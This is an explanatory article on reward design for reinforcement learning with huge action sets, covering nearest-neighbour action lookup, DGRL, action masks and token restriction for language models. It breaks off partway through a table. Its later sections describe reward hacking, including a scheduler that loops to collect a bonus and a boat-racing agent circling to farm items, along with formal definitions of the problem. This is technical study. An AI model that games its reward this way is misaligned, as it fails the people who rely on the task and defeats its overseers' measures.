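# Automatic reward design for reinforcement learning with very large action sets

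## Actions, rewards and learning signals

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward for them, and adjusts its behavior to increase that reward. Engineers have usually decided what earns a reward. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) cites a survey in which 92% of the researchers and practitioners polled said they design rewards by manual trial and error, and 89% said the results were suboptimal. Automatic reward design hands part of this work to a program, which may write the reward as code, learn it from people's judgments, or search through candidates and keep the best.

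Designing a reward gets harder when the learning program has very many actions to choose from at each step. It will try most of them rarely or never, so training yields little information about each one, and a badly chosen reward can waste what little there is. Scheduling systems, online shops that recommend products, some games and all text generators have very large action sets.

### A warehouse scheduler

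A warehouse might have 1,000 waiting orders and 1,000 robots, with new orders arriving as fast as old ones leave. A scheduling program, the agent, assigns one order to one robot at each step throughout the shift. The state is everything the program reads before it decides (the open orders, their deadlines, and each robot's position and battery charge). Each pairing of an order with a robot is an action, and all the pairings available at one step form the action set, or action space, which here contains 1,000 × 1,000 = 1 million actions.

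The policy is the rule that turns a state into a choice. In this example, it is a neural network that outputs a probability for each of the million assignments, and the scheduler draws one at random according to those probabilities. Always choosing the most probable assignment would provide no information about the others.

A rollout is one complete attempt, from the start of the shift to the end. After each step the reward function, a short piece of code, outputs a number, for example 1 for every order that has left on time since the previous step. The return is the sum of these numbers from some step onward, usually with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards. With γ = 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away counts for about 37% of its value. According to the survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), developers of language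 models nearly always set γ to 1, which makes the return a simple sum of the rewards.

The scheduler trains on the reward, but the warehouse's managers will judge the finished scheduler by a benchmark score, perhaps the share of orders that left on time over a hundred test shifts. Their intended objective also includes undamaged parcels and robots that last the year, which the score may not measure.

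### The reward design problem

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), a comparison of methods that let language models write and revise rewards, states the designer's problem in one line:

$$R^* \in \arg\max_{R \in \mathcal{R}} \; \mathbb{E}\big[F(\mathcal{A}_M(R))\big]$$

In the formula, R is a candidate reward from the space 𝓡. The learning procedure 𝒜 uses R to train a policy in the environment M, and F is that policy's benchmark score. The formula uses an expectation because training involves chance, so the same reward can produce a good scheduler on one run and a poor one on the next. The best reward, R*, is the one whose trained policies score highest on average.

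Nobody can tell how good a reward is by reading it, because its quality depends on the policy it produces. Ma and colleagues, who restate the problem for rewards written as code, therefore let the designer learn the value of F only by testing policies. Evaluating each candidate reward may then require a full training run. How well a reward works also depends on 𝒜, so the best reward for one training algorithm and budget may be mediocre for another.

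An agent can sometimes achieve a higher score when its reward differs from the score itself. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), who introduced the formulation in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, compared 3,240 reward functions for a simulated animal over lifetimes of 75,000 steps. The animal lived in a 6×6 grid, with food in one corner and water in another, and had six actions: four moves, eat and drink. The score rose by one for every step on which the animal was not hungry. Drinking added nothing to the score, but the animal could not eat while thirsty. Many reward functions beat the best one based only on hunger, and all of them penalised thirst. The best gave −0.05 when the animal was hungry and thirsty and −0.01 when it was hungry but not thirsty. Almost no other gap between these two values worked. Rewards that made quenched thirst much more attractive kept the animal well watered but underfed.

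An ideal learner would have worked out unaided that water leads to food. *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* (Sorg, Singh and Lewis, 2010) tested the explanation that a designed reward helps because the learner is limited. The agent was a bird that hunted worms along three short corridors, with five actions and a fixed limit on how many steps ahead it could plan. When the bird could plan eight steps, enough to foresee a worm from anywhere in the grid, the plain score (worms eaten) was the best reward. When it could not plan at all, it moved at random and no reward made any difference. In between, a bonus for actions the bird had not tried recently helped a great deal, in some cases as much as two further steps of planning. In a variant where the bird could see a worm only when standing on it, the bird ate about 0.00001 worms per step when trained on the score alone, 0.006 when moving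 at random, and 0.07 with the best reward that included the bonus.

A training reward therefore expresses a goal and also compensates for what the learner cannot observe or predict. A small reward for parking an idle robot near a busy aisle is not part of the warehouse's score, yet it may help a scheduler that cannot connect the parking to an on-time delivery forty steps later. Both experiments were tiny, with five or six actions and a search through simple families of rewards, so they are weak evidence of how large the benefit will be elsewhere. But the reasoning behind them does not depend on size, and all practical learners are limited in some way.

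### Policy gradient, baseline and critic

Most of the methods in later sections train the policy by policy gradient. The idea is to run the current policy, look at the return, and shift the network's weights so that actions from good rollouts become more probable and actions from bad ones less so. In symbols:

$$\nabla J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\,(Z - b)\Big]$$

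Here θ is the weights, J is the expected return, and π_θ(a_t | s_t) is the probability that the policy gives to action a_t in state s_t. Moving the weights along the gradient of the logarithm of this probability makes the action more likely. Z is the return of the rollout, and b is a number called the baseline. The size of Z − b determines how far the weights move, and its sign determines whether they move along the gradient or against it. Setting b to zero gives the classical version, REINFORCE.

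Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026) explain in *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* that subtracting a baseline b does not change the average update, provided that b does not depend on the action taken. Action probabilities always sum to one, so the baseline's effects on the update cancel out on average. The baseline does change how noisy the updates are. Suppose the scheduler picks between two assignments with equal probability, and they lead to 101 and 99 punctual orders. Let a single weight control the log-odds between them. With no baseline, the update is +50.5 when the scheduler draws the better assignment and −49.5 when it draws the worse one. The average is the correct +0.5, but it takes thousands of draws to detect. With a baseline of 100, both draws give exactly +0.5.

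The usual choice for b is the return the policy can expect from the current state. An action's advantage is the return it leads to minus this expected return. The expected return is unknown, so designers commonly train a second network, the critic, to predict it. For example, the critic may predict 400 more punctual orders before an assignment. If one order has then gone out on time and the critic predicts 402 more, the estimated advantage is 1 + 402 − 400 = 3. Poor predictions lead to poor advantage estimates, and for a language model the critic may be a second very large network to train and store.

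PPO, or proximal policy optimization, is a widely used algorithm of this kind. Taking many gradient steps on the same batch reduces the number of rollouts needed, but Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, found that it often produces destructively large policy changes. PPO therefore clips the ratio of each action's new probability to its old one, typically at 20% either way. If an assignment had a probability of 10% and a positive advantage, the objective offers no further gain for raising it above 12%; if the advantage was negative, the objective offers no further gain for lowering it below 8%. On seven simulated robotics tasks, scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result 1, the clipped version averaged 0.82. The version with no clip or other penalty averaged −0.39, largely because it ended up worse than random on one task. The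 actions in those tasks were continuous motor commands, a few numbers per step, so the results are only weak evidence of how well clipping works with long lists of discrete actions.

An untrained scheduler gives each assignment a probability of about one in a million. If the clip limits the growth of a good assignment's probability to a fifth per round of training, that probability needs about 72 rounds to reach 50%. In each round, the assignment must also appear in the rollouts or benefit from what the network learns about similar assignments.

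According to Yang and colleagues, PPO and GRPO (group relative policy optimization) dominate current reinforcement learning for language models. GRPO replaces the critic with a baseline equal to the average reward of several attempts at the same task.

### From seven actions to 10^5000

MiniGrid, a collection of grid-world puzzles about keys, doors and obstacles, has only seven actions: turn left, turn right, move forward, pick up, drop, toggle and done (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026, *When LLM Reward Design Fails*). Much of the evidence on automatically written rewards comes from environments with similarly few actions, or from simulated robots.

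Dulac-Arnold, Evans and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in Large Discrete Action Spaces*, ran early experiments with up to a million actions. In one, the agent chose a whole 20-move route through a grid as a single action. Each move was either right or down, which gives 2^20, or 1,048,576, possible routes. They ultimately wanted to handle larger systems, namely recommenders on the scale of YouTube's or Amazon's, which deal with hundreds of millions of items, and the controls of large industrial plants.

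Those million plans came from only two moves. Large action sets often arise through this kind of multiplication. If the warehouse scheduler had to give all 1,000 robots an order at once, instead of choosing one pair at a time, it would have to choose among 1,000 factorial possible matchings, a number with more than 2,500 digits.

Language models also have a very large set of possible outputs. They write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and Llama 3 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 of them. With a rounded vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are (10^5)^1000, or 10^5000, possible outputs of 1,000 tokens. Training can sample only a tiny fraction of them. Learning is possible largely because the model has already been trained on a great deal of text and so puts nearly all its probability on outputs that make some sense, an advantage the untrained scheduler lacks.

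When the model writes an answer, either each token or the complete answer can be treated as an action. If each token is an action, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, the action set is the vocabulary, and an answer is a rollout of perhaps 1,000 steps in which the reward is usually zero until the end. If the complete answer is a single action, the model chooses once from a set of 10^5000 possible answers. Researchers call this second version a bandit problem, after the slot machine, where each pull gives one payout.

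The policy gradient is the same whether the whole answer is treated as one action or each token is treated as a separate action, provided there is one reward at the end and one baseline for the whole answer. This is because the log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. The choice matters when a designer wants to treat some tokens differently from others. A critic that predicts success halfway through a proof, or a reward for each correct step, needs the token-by-token description. In the one-action description, every token gets the same credit, including the tokens of a wrong step in a solution that happened to end correctly.

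### Two ways for a reward to fail

Suppose the warehouse scheduler is rewarded for every assignment it makes. It may learn to assign an order, cancel it and assign it again, which increases the return while the parcels stay on the shelf. This is reward hacking, in which a policy gains more reward while doing worse on the intended objective.

Now suppose the warehouse scheduler receives a reward only when an entire shift passes without a late order. This sparse reward is hard to cheat, but an untrained scheduler will never receive it. Z is then 0 in every rollout, and an accurate baseline is also 0. Every term in the policy gradient sum is therefore 0, so the weights don't change.

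A MiniGrid puzzle called DoorKey shows that a reward can give too little signal even when the agent has only seven actions. The agent must find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. On an 8×8 grid, Wang and colleagues trained it for 3,000 attempts on the success reward alone, and it succeeded 2.3% of the time. With extra rewards that a language model wrote and then revised after short trial runs, which added up to 1,500 attempts, it reached 97.6%. On a 5×5 grid, the agent reached 99.8% with the success reward alone, and adding the language model's first-draft rewards lowered the average to 85.3%. Results varied widely between repetitions, so a few bad drafts probably caused most of that drop. Even so, the results fit the worm-hunting bird example, where extra reward helped mainly when the learner could not find its way without it.

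The remedies conflict. Intermediate rewards can guide a stalled learner, but Yang and colleagues point out that each one also gives the policy something new to exploit. A designer therefore needs to know which problem a run has, and Wang and colleagues use two simple rules to tell on their grid worlds. An average reward above 0.5 with a success rate below 20% suggests that the agent is collecting reward without doing the task. If the average reward and the success rate are both below 0.1, the reward is probably too weak to guide the agent.

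## Making a very large action set manageable

The million possible assignments in the warehouse make it hard for the scheduler to compute which one to choose at each step. They also make it hard to learn which ones are good, because the scheduler will never try most of them during training.

Some methods choose actions with a critic that takes both the state and an action as input. Its output, Q(s, a), estimates the return after taking action a in state s. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues point out that such a critic can apply what it learns about one action to others. If its input describes an assignment by features, such as the robot's position and the order's deadline, one late delivery also lowers its estimates for similar assignments, including untried ones. But finding the best assignment takes a million evaluations, which at 10 microseconds each is 10 seconds per decision.

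A network with one output per action scores every action in a single pass, but it needs a million outputs for a million actions. Fourati, Aggarwal and Alouini (2024) observe in *Stochastic Q-learning for Large Discrete Action Spaces* that it also makes no use of similarities between actions. A scheduler that makes 10,000 assignments per shift would need at least 100 shifts to try each of the million actions once.

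### Nearest-neighbor lookup

Dulac-Arnold and colleagues designed an architecture called Wolpertinger to ease both problems. It represents each action as a point in space, called the action's embedding. A network called the actor takes the state as input and outputs another point, the proto-action, which usually doesn't match any real action. A search then finds the k real actions nearest to the proto-action, the critic scores them, and the agent takes the one with the highest score. With an approximate search index, the lookup time grows only logarithmically with the number of actions. During training, the proto-action moves in the direction that increases the critic's estimate.

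Scoring several neighbors guards against a bad action that happens to lie among good ones. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues worked out how much this helps in a simplified case. Each neighbor has a probability p of being bad, with a value c below the value at the proto-action. Otherwise its value lies anywhere within b of that value, with equal probability. On average, the best of the k neighbors then falls short of the highest possible value by

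$$p^k(c-b) + \frac{2b}{k+1}\cdot\frac{1-p^{k+1}}{1-p}$$

With p = 0.2, b = 1 and c = 10, the shortfall is 3.0 for one neighbor, 0.42 for five and 0.12 for twenty, so most of the benefit comes from the first few neighbors. In the paper's experiments, which had up to a million actions, scoring 5% or 10% of the actions worked about as well as scoring all of them.

All this assumes that the good actions are near the proto-action, or that the critic's estimates rise toward them. A small example shows what happens otherwise. Nine robots stand in a row, one meter apart, and there is an order beside one of them. Sending a robot earns 10 points minus 2 for every meter it travels. Each action's embedding is the robot's number, and the lookup uses k = 3. In one version of the warehouse, the robots are numbered by position, and in the other by date of purchase.

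| Robot number | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward, numbered by position | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 8 | 6 |
| Reward, numbered by purchase date | 8 | 0 | 4 | 6 | 2 | −2 | 8 | 6 | 10 |

Suppose the critic is accurate and the actor starts with a proto-action of 4.2. The nearest robots are 4, 5 and 3. If the robots are numbered by position, these earn rewards of 4, 6 and 2, so the agent sends robot 5. The critic's estimates increase towards robot 7, the best choice, so training moves the proto-action up until it reaches 7.

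When the robots are numbered by purchase date, the same three robots earn 6, 2 and 4. The agent sends robot 4, and training settles there because the estimates are lower on both sides of it. Robot 9 would earn 10, but it is the farthest from the proto-action, so the critic would score it only if k = 9, which is a full search. Random exploration would soon find the best of nine robots but could take a very long time to find the best of a million assignments.

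The robots and their rewards are the same in both versions. Lookup therefore depends on both the reward and the embedding. Actions with nearby embeddings should lead to similar returns. Using each robot's floor position as its embedding would fix the example without changing the reward.

### Searching a random subset

Fourati and colleagues don't use an embedding. They modify Q-learning, a standard algorithm that updates its estimate of Q(s, a) towards the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. Q-learning normally searches all n actions for the best one, both to update the estimate and to decide what to do. Their stochastic version searches only a random sample of about log n actions (about 14 for a million actions), plus a similarly small number that the agent recently chose as best.

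A random sample of 14 actions contains one of the best 5% about half the time, but only about one in 70,000 such samples contains the single best action. The method makes no assumption about which actions resemble each other, but it works best when many actions are nearly as good as the best one. If only one assignment in a million earned any reward, the sample would almost always miss it, and the memory of recent choices would help only after the agent had found it.

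Fourati and colleagues prove that the basic version of their algorithm converges. On simulated control tasks, with continuous motor commands divided into discrete values, their methods ran faster than the full search and sometimes earned more reward. Sampling reduces computation, but by itself it gives the agent no information about actions it has never tried.

### Distance-Guided Reinforcement Learning

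A shop that chooses one of 67 stock levels for each of 20 products has 67^20 possible actions, about 3 × 10^36. Wolpertinger's lookup needs a table of all the actions, which is impossible at this size. *Breaking the Grid* (Hoppe, Akkerman and colleagues, 2026) introduces Distance-Guided Reinforcement Learning (DGRL), which keeps the proto-action and the critic but builds a new list of neighbors at each step.

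The proto-action has one coordinate per product. To build a candidate, DGRL draws each coordinate separately from the whole numbers within a distance L of the proto-action's coordinate, favoring closer ones. If the proto-action for a product is 30 and L is 4, it draws 30 with a probability of 20% and 34 with a probability of 4%. It draws K candidates this way and adds the proto-action rounded to the nearest real action. The critic scores them all, and the agent takes the best one, except that during training it sometimes takes a lower-ranked one to explore.

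For the stock problem, Hoppe and colleagues used L = 4 and K = 40. The neighborhood then contains 9^20 combinations, about 10^19, so 40 draws will practically never include the best one. They acknowledge this and rely on the training rule to bring the proto-action close to a good combination, using the draws only to refine the choice locally.

The training rule adds random noise to the proto-action, rounds the results to get 40 other candidates, and averages these with weights that favor high scores:

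$$\bar{a} = \sum_i a_i\,\frac{e^{Q(s,a_i)/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{Q(s,a_j)/\tau}}$$

Here a_i is a candidate and τ, set to 0.01, controls how strongly the best scores dominate. If one candidate stocks 30 units of a product and scores 0.50, and another stocks 34 and scores 0.52, the weighted average is 33.5 units. Training then adjusts the actor's weights to move the proto-action toward this target. Averaging makes the target less sensitive to a single action that the critic has overrated.

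Hoppe and colleagues prove that the randomness in this update does not grow with the number of actions, as it does for an ordinary policy gradient. They also prove that a small update improves the proto-action's estimated value, but this proof assumes that the value changes smoothly between neighboring actions, which was not true in the robot example. Wide noise offers some protection, since it could put robot 9 among the candidates and pull the proto-action towards it. But with 20 coordinates, random noise will rarely find a good combination that has no good neighbors.

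Only three of the six methods compared with DGRL could run on the largest problems. One was Cacla, which just rounds the proto-action. The other two were versions of Dynamic Neighborhood Construction (DNC), which searches by changing one coordinate at a time. The table gives the highest median over ten training runs reached at any point in training. For DNC, it uses the version that sometimes accepts a worse action to escape a dead end.

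| Task | Number of actions | DGRL | DNC | Cacla | DGRL's gain over DNC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze, directions in order | 17^10 ≈ 2 × 10^12 | 9.63 | 9.69 | −0.05 | none |
| Maze, directions shuffled | 17^10 ≈ 2 × 10^12 | 9.29 | 5.59 | 0.39 | 66% |
| Job scheduling | 10^10 | 4,033 | 0.58 | 678 | very large, as DNC scored near zero |
| Film recommendation | 343^10 ≈ 2 × 10^25 | 1,942 | 784 | 733 | 147% |
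| Stock levels | 67^20 ≈ 3 × 10^36 | −328,336 | −362,376 | −350,824 | 9% |

The paper reports gains of up to 66% and action sets of up to 10^36 actions, but these figures come from different tasks. DGRL's 66% gain was in a maze where the agent adds up ten movements, each chosen from 17 options in scrambled order. It had no advantage when the options were ordered. In the task with 10^36 actions, DGRL gained 9% over DNC and 6% over DNC's other version.

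The shuffled maze and the film task are the most interesting results, because actions with neighboring numbers are not necessarily similar there and the proof of improvement does not apply. The method may have succeeded in the maze partly because many combinations of ten movements lead to nearly the same place, which makes good actions plentiful. The comparison also mixes two differences, since DNC used both a different training rule and a different search. Hoppe and colleagues separated the effects of the two in the large ordered maze, but not in the shuffled maze, where the gap was wide.

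DGRL took about 3 milliseconds per step whether the maze had 5^5 or 50^50 actions, while DNC's time per step rose from 13 to 80 milliseconds. But a trained policy depends on the order of its actions. In a small maze with 625 actions, shuffling the directions after training made every method fail. With the directions kept in order, DGRL kept most of its score when the maze gained two new directions but failed when it gained four. A warehouse that adds and retires robots every week would need an embedding that stays valid as its set of actions changes.

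### Removing actions

A designer who knows that some actions are useless can remove them with an action mask, a rule that sets the probability of certain actions to zero in certain states. If 400 of the warehouse's 1,000 robots are charging, masking their assignments cuts the total from a million to 600,000. This reduces both difficulties at once, and it works even if neighboring actions aren't similar. However, the mask must leave in at least one action that is as good as the best one it removes. A poor reward may only slow learning, but training can't recover a masked action because that action never appears in a rollout.

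Potteiger, Samaddar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping and Action Masking for Compositional Tasks using Behavior Trees*, used ChatGPT-5 to design action masks and rewards together. A behavior tree is a branching set of conditions that a program checks from the top at every step. For each subtask, the language model wrote one test for whether the agent had finished and another for whether it was near the relevant object. The agent gains reward when a test becomes true and loses reward if it becomes false again. The same tests select the mask, so the agent may only turn or move forward when it is far from a door, and may only turn or operate the door when it is beside it.

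A logic solver, a program that searches for cases in which a set of conditions fails, checked the tests. One draft counted a door as done only while it was visibly open, so the test became false once the agent stood in the doorway. The solver caught this error and the language model corrected it. The solver checked the tests of progress but not the lists of permitted actions, so its checks did not establish that each mask left the right actions in. A mistake in a test also does more harm when the rewards and masks share it. If the test for being near the door never came true, the agent would lose a small reward and never get permission to open the door.

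The gains came in environments with few actions. In LockedRoom, a MiniGrid puzzle with the usual seven actions, agents with masks averaged at least 80% success over four training runs, compared with at most 70% for agents without masks. In a task where a simulated gripper moves a block to one of two targets, agents without masks sometimes did better. Potteiger and colleagues attribute this to masks that ruled out a better solution, though the difference was within the variation between runs. Cutting seven actions to three is a weak test of masking, which is most attractive for sets of a million actions.

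A language model can also redesign the action set itself. In *Designing Observation and Action Models for Efficient Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026), a system called LOAM has a language model write several candidate designs for what the agent observes and which actions it can take. Because the designs vary in quality, LOAM trains them in a race and gives priority to the most promising. On two collections of simulated robot tasks, HumanoidBench and Isaac Lab, it learned faster and reached better final performance than handcrafted designs. Results on robot control are little evidence of how LOAM would handle long lists of separate choices, though. As with masks, the policy cannot use an action that the design leaves out. And if the race judges designs by their early reward, a design that starts slowly may lose before its advantages appear.

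### Fewer choices for a language model

Masks for text can follow fixed rules. Yang and colleagues describe methods that block any token that would break a required grammar, or that restrict a model to valid function names. These masks are fairly safe, because a token that makes the output invalid is seldom the right one.

An agent that acts through text may be able to choose among whole actions instead of tokens. *RLiD* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a model a labeled menu of the actions it can execute and trains the probabilities of the menu items directly. The model picks an item in a single pass, so it cannot produce an invalid action, but it can pick a good action only if the menu contains one. The same action can be phrased in many ways, and ordinary training adds noise by adjusting the probability of whichever phrasing the model happened to use. The paper shows that averaging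 over the phrasings removes this noise without changing the average update.

When there is no menu or grammar, the model's own probabilities can be used to filter the actions. Pang, Lu and colleagues (2026) do this in *Reinforcement Learning with Promising Tokens for Large Language Models*. At each position, they keep only the K most probable tokens, usually four out of a vocabulary of more than 50,000, and rescale their probabilities to sum to one. Developers often restrict sampling this way but compute the update over the full vocabulary. Pang and colleagues store the list of permitted tokens and apply it in the update too. In the conference version, they attribute the gain to this match between sampling and updating, not to restricted sampling alone.

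They trained Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, with and without the restriction. Under GRPO, the restriction raised accuracy on the mathematics set Math-17k from 34.7% to 38.3% and the average over six test sets from 36.2% to 37.9%. On the AIME mathematics competition, accuracy rose from 20.0% to 23.3% on the 2024 problems but fell from 19.3% to 18.0% on the 2025 problems. Each year has only 30 problems, so these changes amount to about one problem or less. Among the list sizes they tried on Math-17k, lists of four did best, and lists of 32 lost most of the benefit.

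To check that the lists keep the good tokens, Pang and colleagues measured how often the tokens of known correct solutions rank near the top. For grade-school mathematics, 95.3% of the tokens in reference solutions were among Qwen3-8B's top four, and 99.2% were among its top 32. A single missing token rules out that exact solution, so if misses were independent, top-four lists would permit only about 0.8% of 100-token reference solutions, and top-32 lists about 45%. These figures overstate the harm, because the model can often reach the same answer in other words. In the model's own correct answers, 99.9% of the tokens were in the top four, but this mostly describes problems it could already solve. Pang and colleagues accept that the few excluded tokens could matter for complex reasoning.

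Other researchers disagree about how much improbable tokens are worth. *Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs* (Yang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) found that these tokens produce very large gradients that crowd out learning about common tokens, which supports restricting the action set. *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (Huang, Xu and colleagues) attributes stalled progress to the gradual loss of valuable improbable tokens. Both could be right if most improbable tokens are noise and a few lead to better solutions. A top-four list removes both kinds. Because the list comes from the current policy, an excluded token can return if training happens to raise its rank, but until then it cannot receive credit of its own.

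## How agents exploit hand-written rewards

A hand-written reward is usually a weighted sum of several terms. For the warehouse scheduler, a designer might write:

$$R = 1\cdot(\text{orders out on time}) - 0.01\cdot(\text{meters driven}) - 5\cdot(\text{parcels damaged}) + 0.02\cdot(\text{robots carrying a parcel})$$

These weights penalize one damaged parcel as much as five missed deadlines or 500 meters of driving. The designer probably guessed the weights, trained a scheduler, watched what it did and adjusted them, rather than measuring either trade-off. The last term is there only to guide training. The managers don't care how many robots are carrying parcels, but a robot must carry a parcel before it can deliver it.

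Adding hints like this is called reward shaping. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) found it in at least 13 of 19 publications on self-driving cars. One reward penalized lane changes, which discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. Knox and colleagues warn that shaping can speed up learning while lowering the best performance the agent can reach. A designer who looks only at learning speed will miss this loss in performance.

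### Rewards that fit only one algorithm

In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 experts, 92% of whom designed rewards by trial and error, and then studied how trial and error affects a reward. They used a 200-step version of the world in which a simulated animal must drink before it can eat, with the same six actions. Each reward consisted of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

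Booth and colleagues compared 5,196 such rewards while changing the discount factor, the learning rate or the training algorithm. They ranked the rewards by how long the trained animals went without hunger. The rankings were largely uncorrelated across settings, and some rewards did well in one setting but badly in another. A designer who tunes a reward with one algorithm may therefore overfit it to that algorithm, choosing a reward that works well there but does worse than some alternative across a wider range of settings.

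They also asked 30 practitioners to choose an algorithm, its settings and a reward, and to train the best animal they could. 68% overfit their rewards, and 53% wrote a reward whose optimal policy did the task poorly, judged by what they had intended. Booth and colleagues trace many of these errors to a habit of scoring each situation by how good it looks. Being hungry but not thirsty is better than being both, so it seems to deserve a moderate reward. But the agent maximizes its total reward over time, and it can collect that moderate reward at almost every step by standing next to the water.

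### A bonus worth more than the goal

The carrying bonus in the warehouse has the same flaw. Take a single robot with a single order, ignore the other penalties, and let the episode end with a reward of 1 when the robot delivers. With a discount factor of 0.99, a robot that carries the parcel forever earns

$$0.02\,(1 + 0.99 + 0.99^2 + \cdots) = \frac{0.02}{1-0.99} = 2$$

A robot that delivers after 20 steps earns 0.36 in bonuses and 0.82 for the delivery, or 1.18 in total. Driving in circles with the parcel earns bonuses worth 2, so it is the best policy under this reward. A shorter route wouldn't help, because even at the customer's door, delivering immediately earns only 1 point.

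Any bonus above 0.01 per step has this effect at a discount factor of 0.99. At 0.9, an endless bonus of 0.02 per step is worth only 0.2, so the robot does best to deliver. A reward that works at one discount factor can therefore fail at another, which is one way a designer can overfit it. With no discounting, as is usual for language models, the 0.02 bonus is worth more than the delivery whenever more than 50 steps remain in the episode.

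Yang and colleagues recount the best-known real case, which comes from a boat-racing game. The agent earned reward for collecting items as well as for winning, so it circled a small area, kept picking up the same items, and never finished the race.

### Potential-based shaping

In 1999, Ng, Harada and Russell published a way to add hints without creating such loops. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, as a rough measure of progress. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives the extra reward

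$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

The robot now receives a reward for gaining potential and a penalty for losing it. Suppose Φ is 0.5 while the robot carries the parcel and 0 otherwise. Picking up the parcel gives a reward of 0.99 × 0.5 = 0.495. Putting it down on the next step gives a penalty of 0.5, discounted to 0.495, so the loop earns nothing. Driving around with the parcel gives a penalty of 0.005 per step.

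The same cancellation happens on any path. Over n steps, the discounted extra rewards add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{n-1}\gamma^t\big(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big)=\gamma^n\,\Phi(s_n)-\Phi(s_0)$$

because every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Without discounting, a path that returns to its starting state earns zero. With discounting, the last term is zero if the final state has a potential of 0, and it shrinks to nothing if the episode never ends. Either way the total is −Φ(s₀), whatever the agent does in between. Every policy's return changes by the same amount, so the best policy remains the best.

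This guarantee doesn't fix flaws in the original reward, so a scheduler that could gain reward by canceling and reassigning orders still can. It also doesn't ensure faster learning. A potential that rises towards a dead end may mislead an agent for a long time, even though the optimal policy hasn't changed. The guarantee also requires the final state to have a potential of 0. If a flat battery ended the episode and the designer left the potential at 0.5, the robot would keep that bonus even though it had failed.

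Some useful bonuses don't fit the formula. The worm-hunting bird gained most from a bonus for actions it had not tried recently, which is not a difference between the potentials of two states. Knox and colleagues recommend that designers who still want such bonuses keep the shaping separate from the true reward and report both returns.

### Hackable pairs of rewards

Potential-based shaping avoids adding new flaws, but a designer would also like to know whether a simplified reward is safe to begin with. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave a formal definition. Let J₁(π) and J₂(π) be the expected returns of a policy π under two rewards, one standing for the intended objective and the other for what the designer wrote. The pair is hackable, relative to a given set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ with

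$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

In other words, it is possible to move from one policy to another and gain written reward while losing true reward.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room at 1 but rewards the robot only for the attic. One policy cleans only the attic, for a written reward of 1 and a true value of 1. Another cleans the bedroom and the kitchen, for a written reward of 0 and a true value of 2. The written and true rewards rank these policies in opposite orders, so the pair of rewards is hackable. If the owner rewards both the attic and the bedroom, the pair is unhackable, because cleaning the unrewarded kitchen adds at most 1 to the true value, which is never more than the value of cleaning one more rewarded room.

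Whether a cleaning robot can hack a reward depends on what the robot is able to do. Suppose the goal is to clean as many rooms as possible, but the reward counts only the attic. In a house with only an attic and a bedroom, this reward is unhackable, because a robot that skips the attic can clean at most one room, which is no more than it would clean by doing the attic alone. Adding a kitchen makes the same reward hackable, because cleaning only the attic then earns more reward than cleaning the other two rooms, even though fewer rooms get cleaned.

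However, this holds only if the robot follows a fixed plan. If it can also choose at random, one policy in the two-room house could clean the attic 60% of the time and never clean the bedroom, while another cleans the attic 50% of the time and always cleans the bedroom. The first earns more written reward (0.6 against 0.5) but has less true value (0.6 against 1.5). Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that if an agent can vary its action probabilities freely, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them ranks all policies as equal. Considering only nearly optimal policies doesn't avoid the problem.

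The reason is that expected return is a weighted sum of how often the policy takes each action in each state. If two rewards weight these frequencies in different directions, some small change in the policy raises one return and lowers the other. A finite list of policies may not include such small changes. Skalse and colleagues therefore also state that, on a finite list, every reward has a useful unhackable partner. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this theorem by requiring that the policies' action frequencies not all lie on one line. A list of two policies can fail this condition.

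By this standard, almost every imperfect reward for a neural network is hackable, so the definition is too strict to show which rewards are dangerous in practice. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that a hackable reward doesn't guarantee hacking. Training may never find the bad policy, and a reward counts as hackable whether the possible loss is tiny or disastrous.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes defining reward hacking relative to a base policy, such as ordinary human driving. The written reward must correlate with the true one on the situations and actions that the base policy produces. An agent hacks the written reward if it optimizes that reward and ends up with less true reward than the base policy earns. This gives a practical threshold, but the correlation provides little information about actions that the base policy rarely takes. If human dispatchers have only ever used a few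 thousand of the warehouse's million assignments, a reward could correlate well with the true one on their records and still be badly wrong on the rest.

### Pan's experiments with more capable agents

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested whether more capable agents exploit flawed rewards more. They wrote nine flawed rewards for four environments and paired each with a "true reward" that represented the intended objective. They trained neural networks of different sizes on the flawed rewards. In each environment, the largest network had between 100 and 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest.

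| Environment | Actions at each step | Flawed rewards | True reward fell | Fall was sudden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
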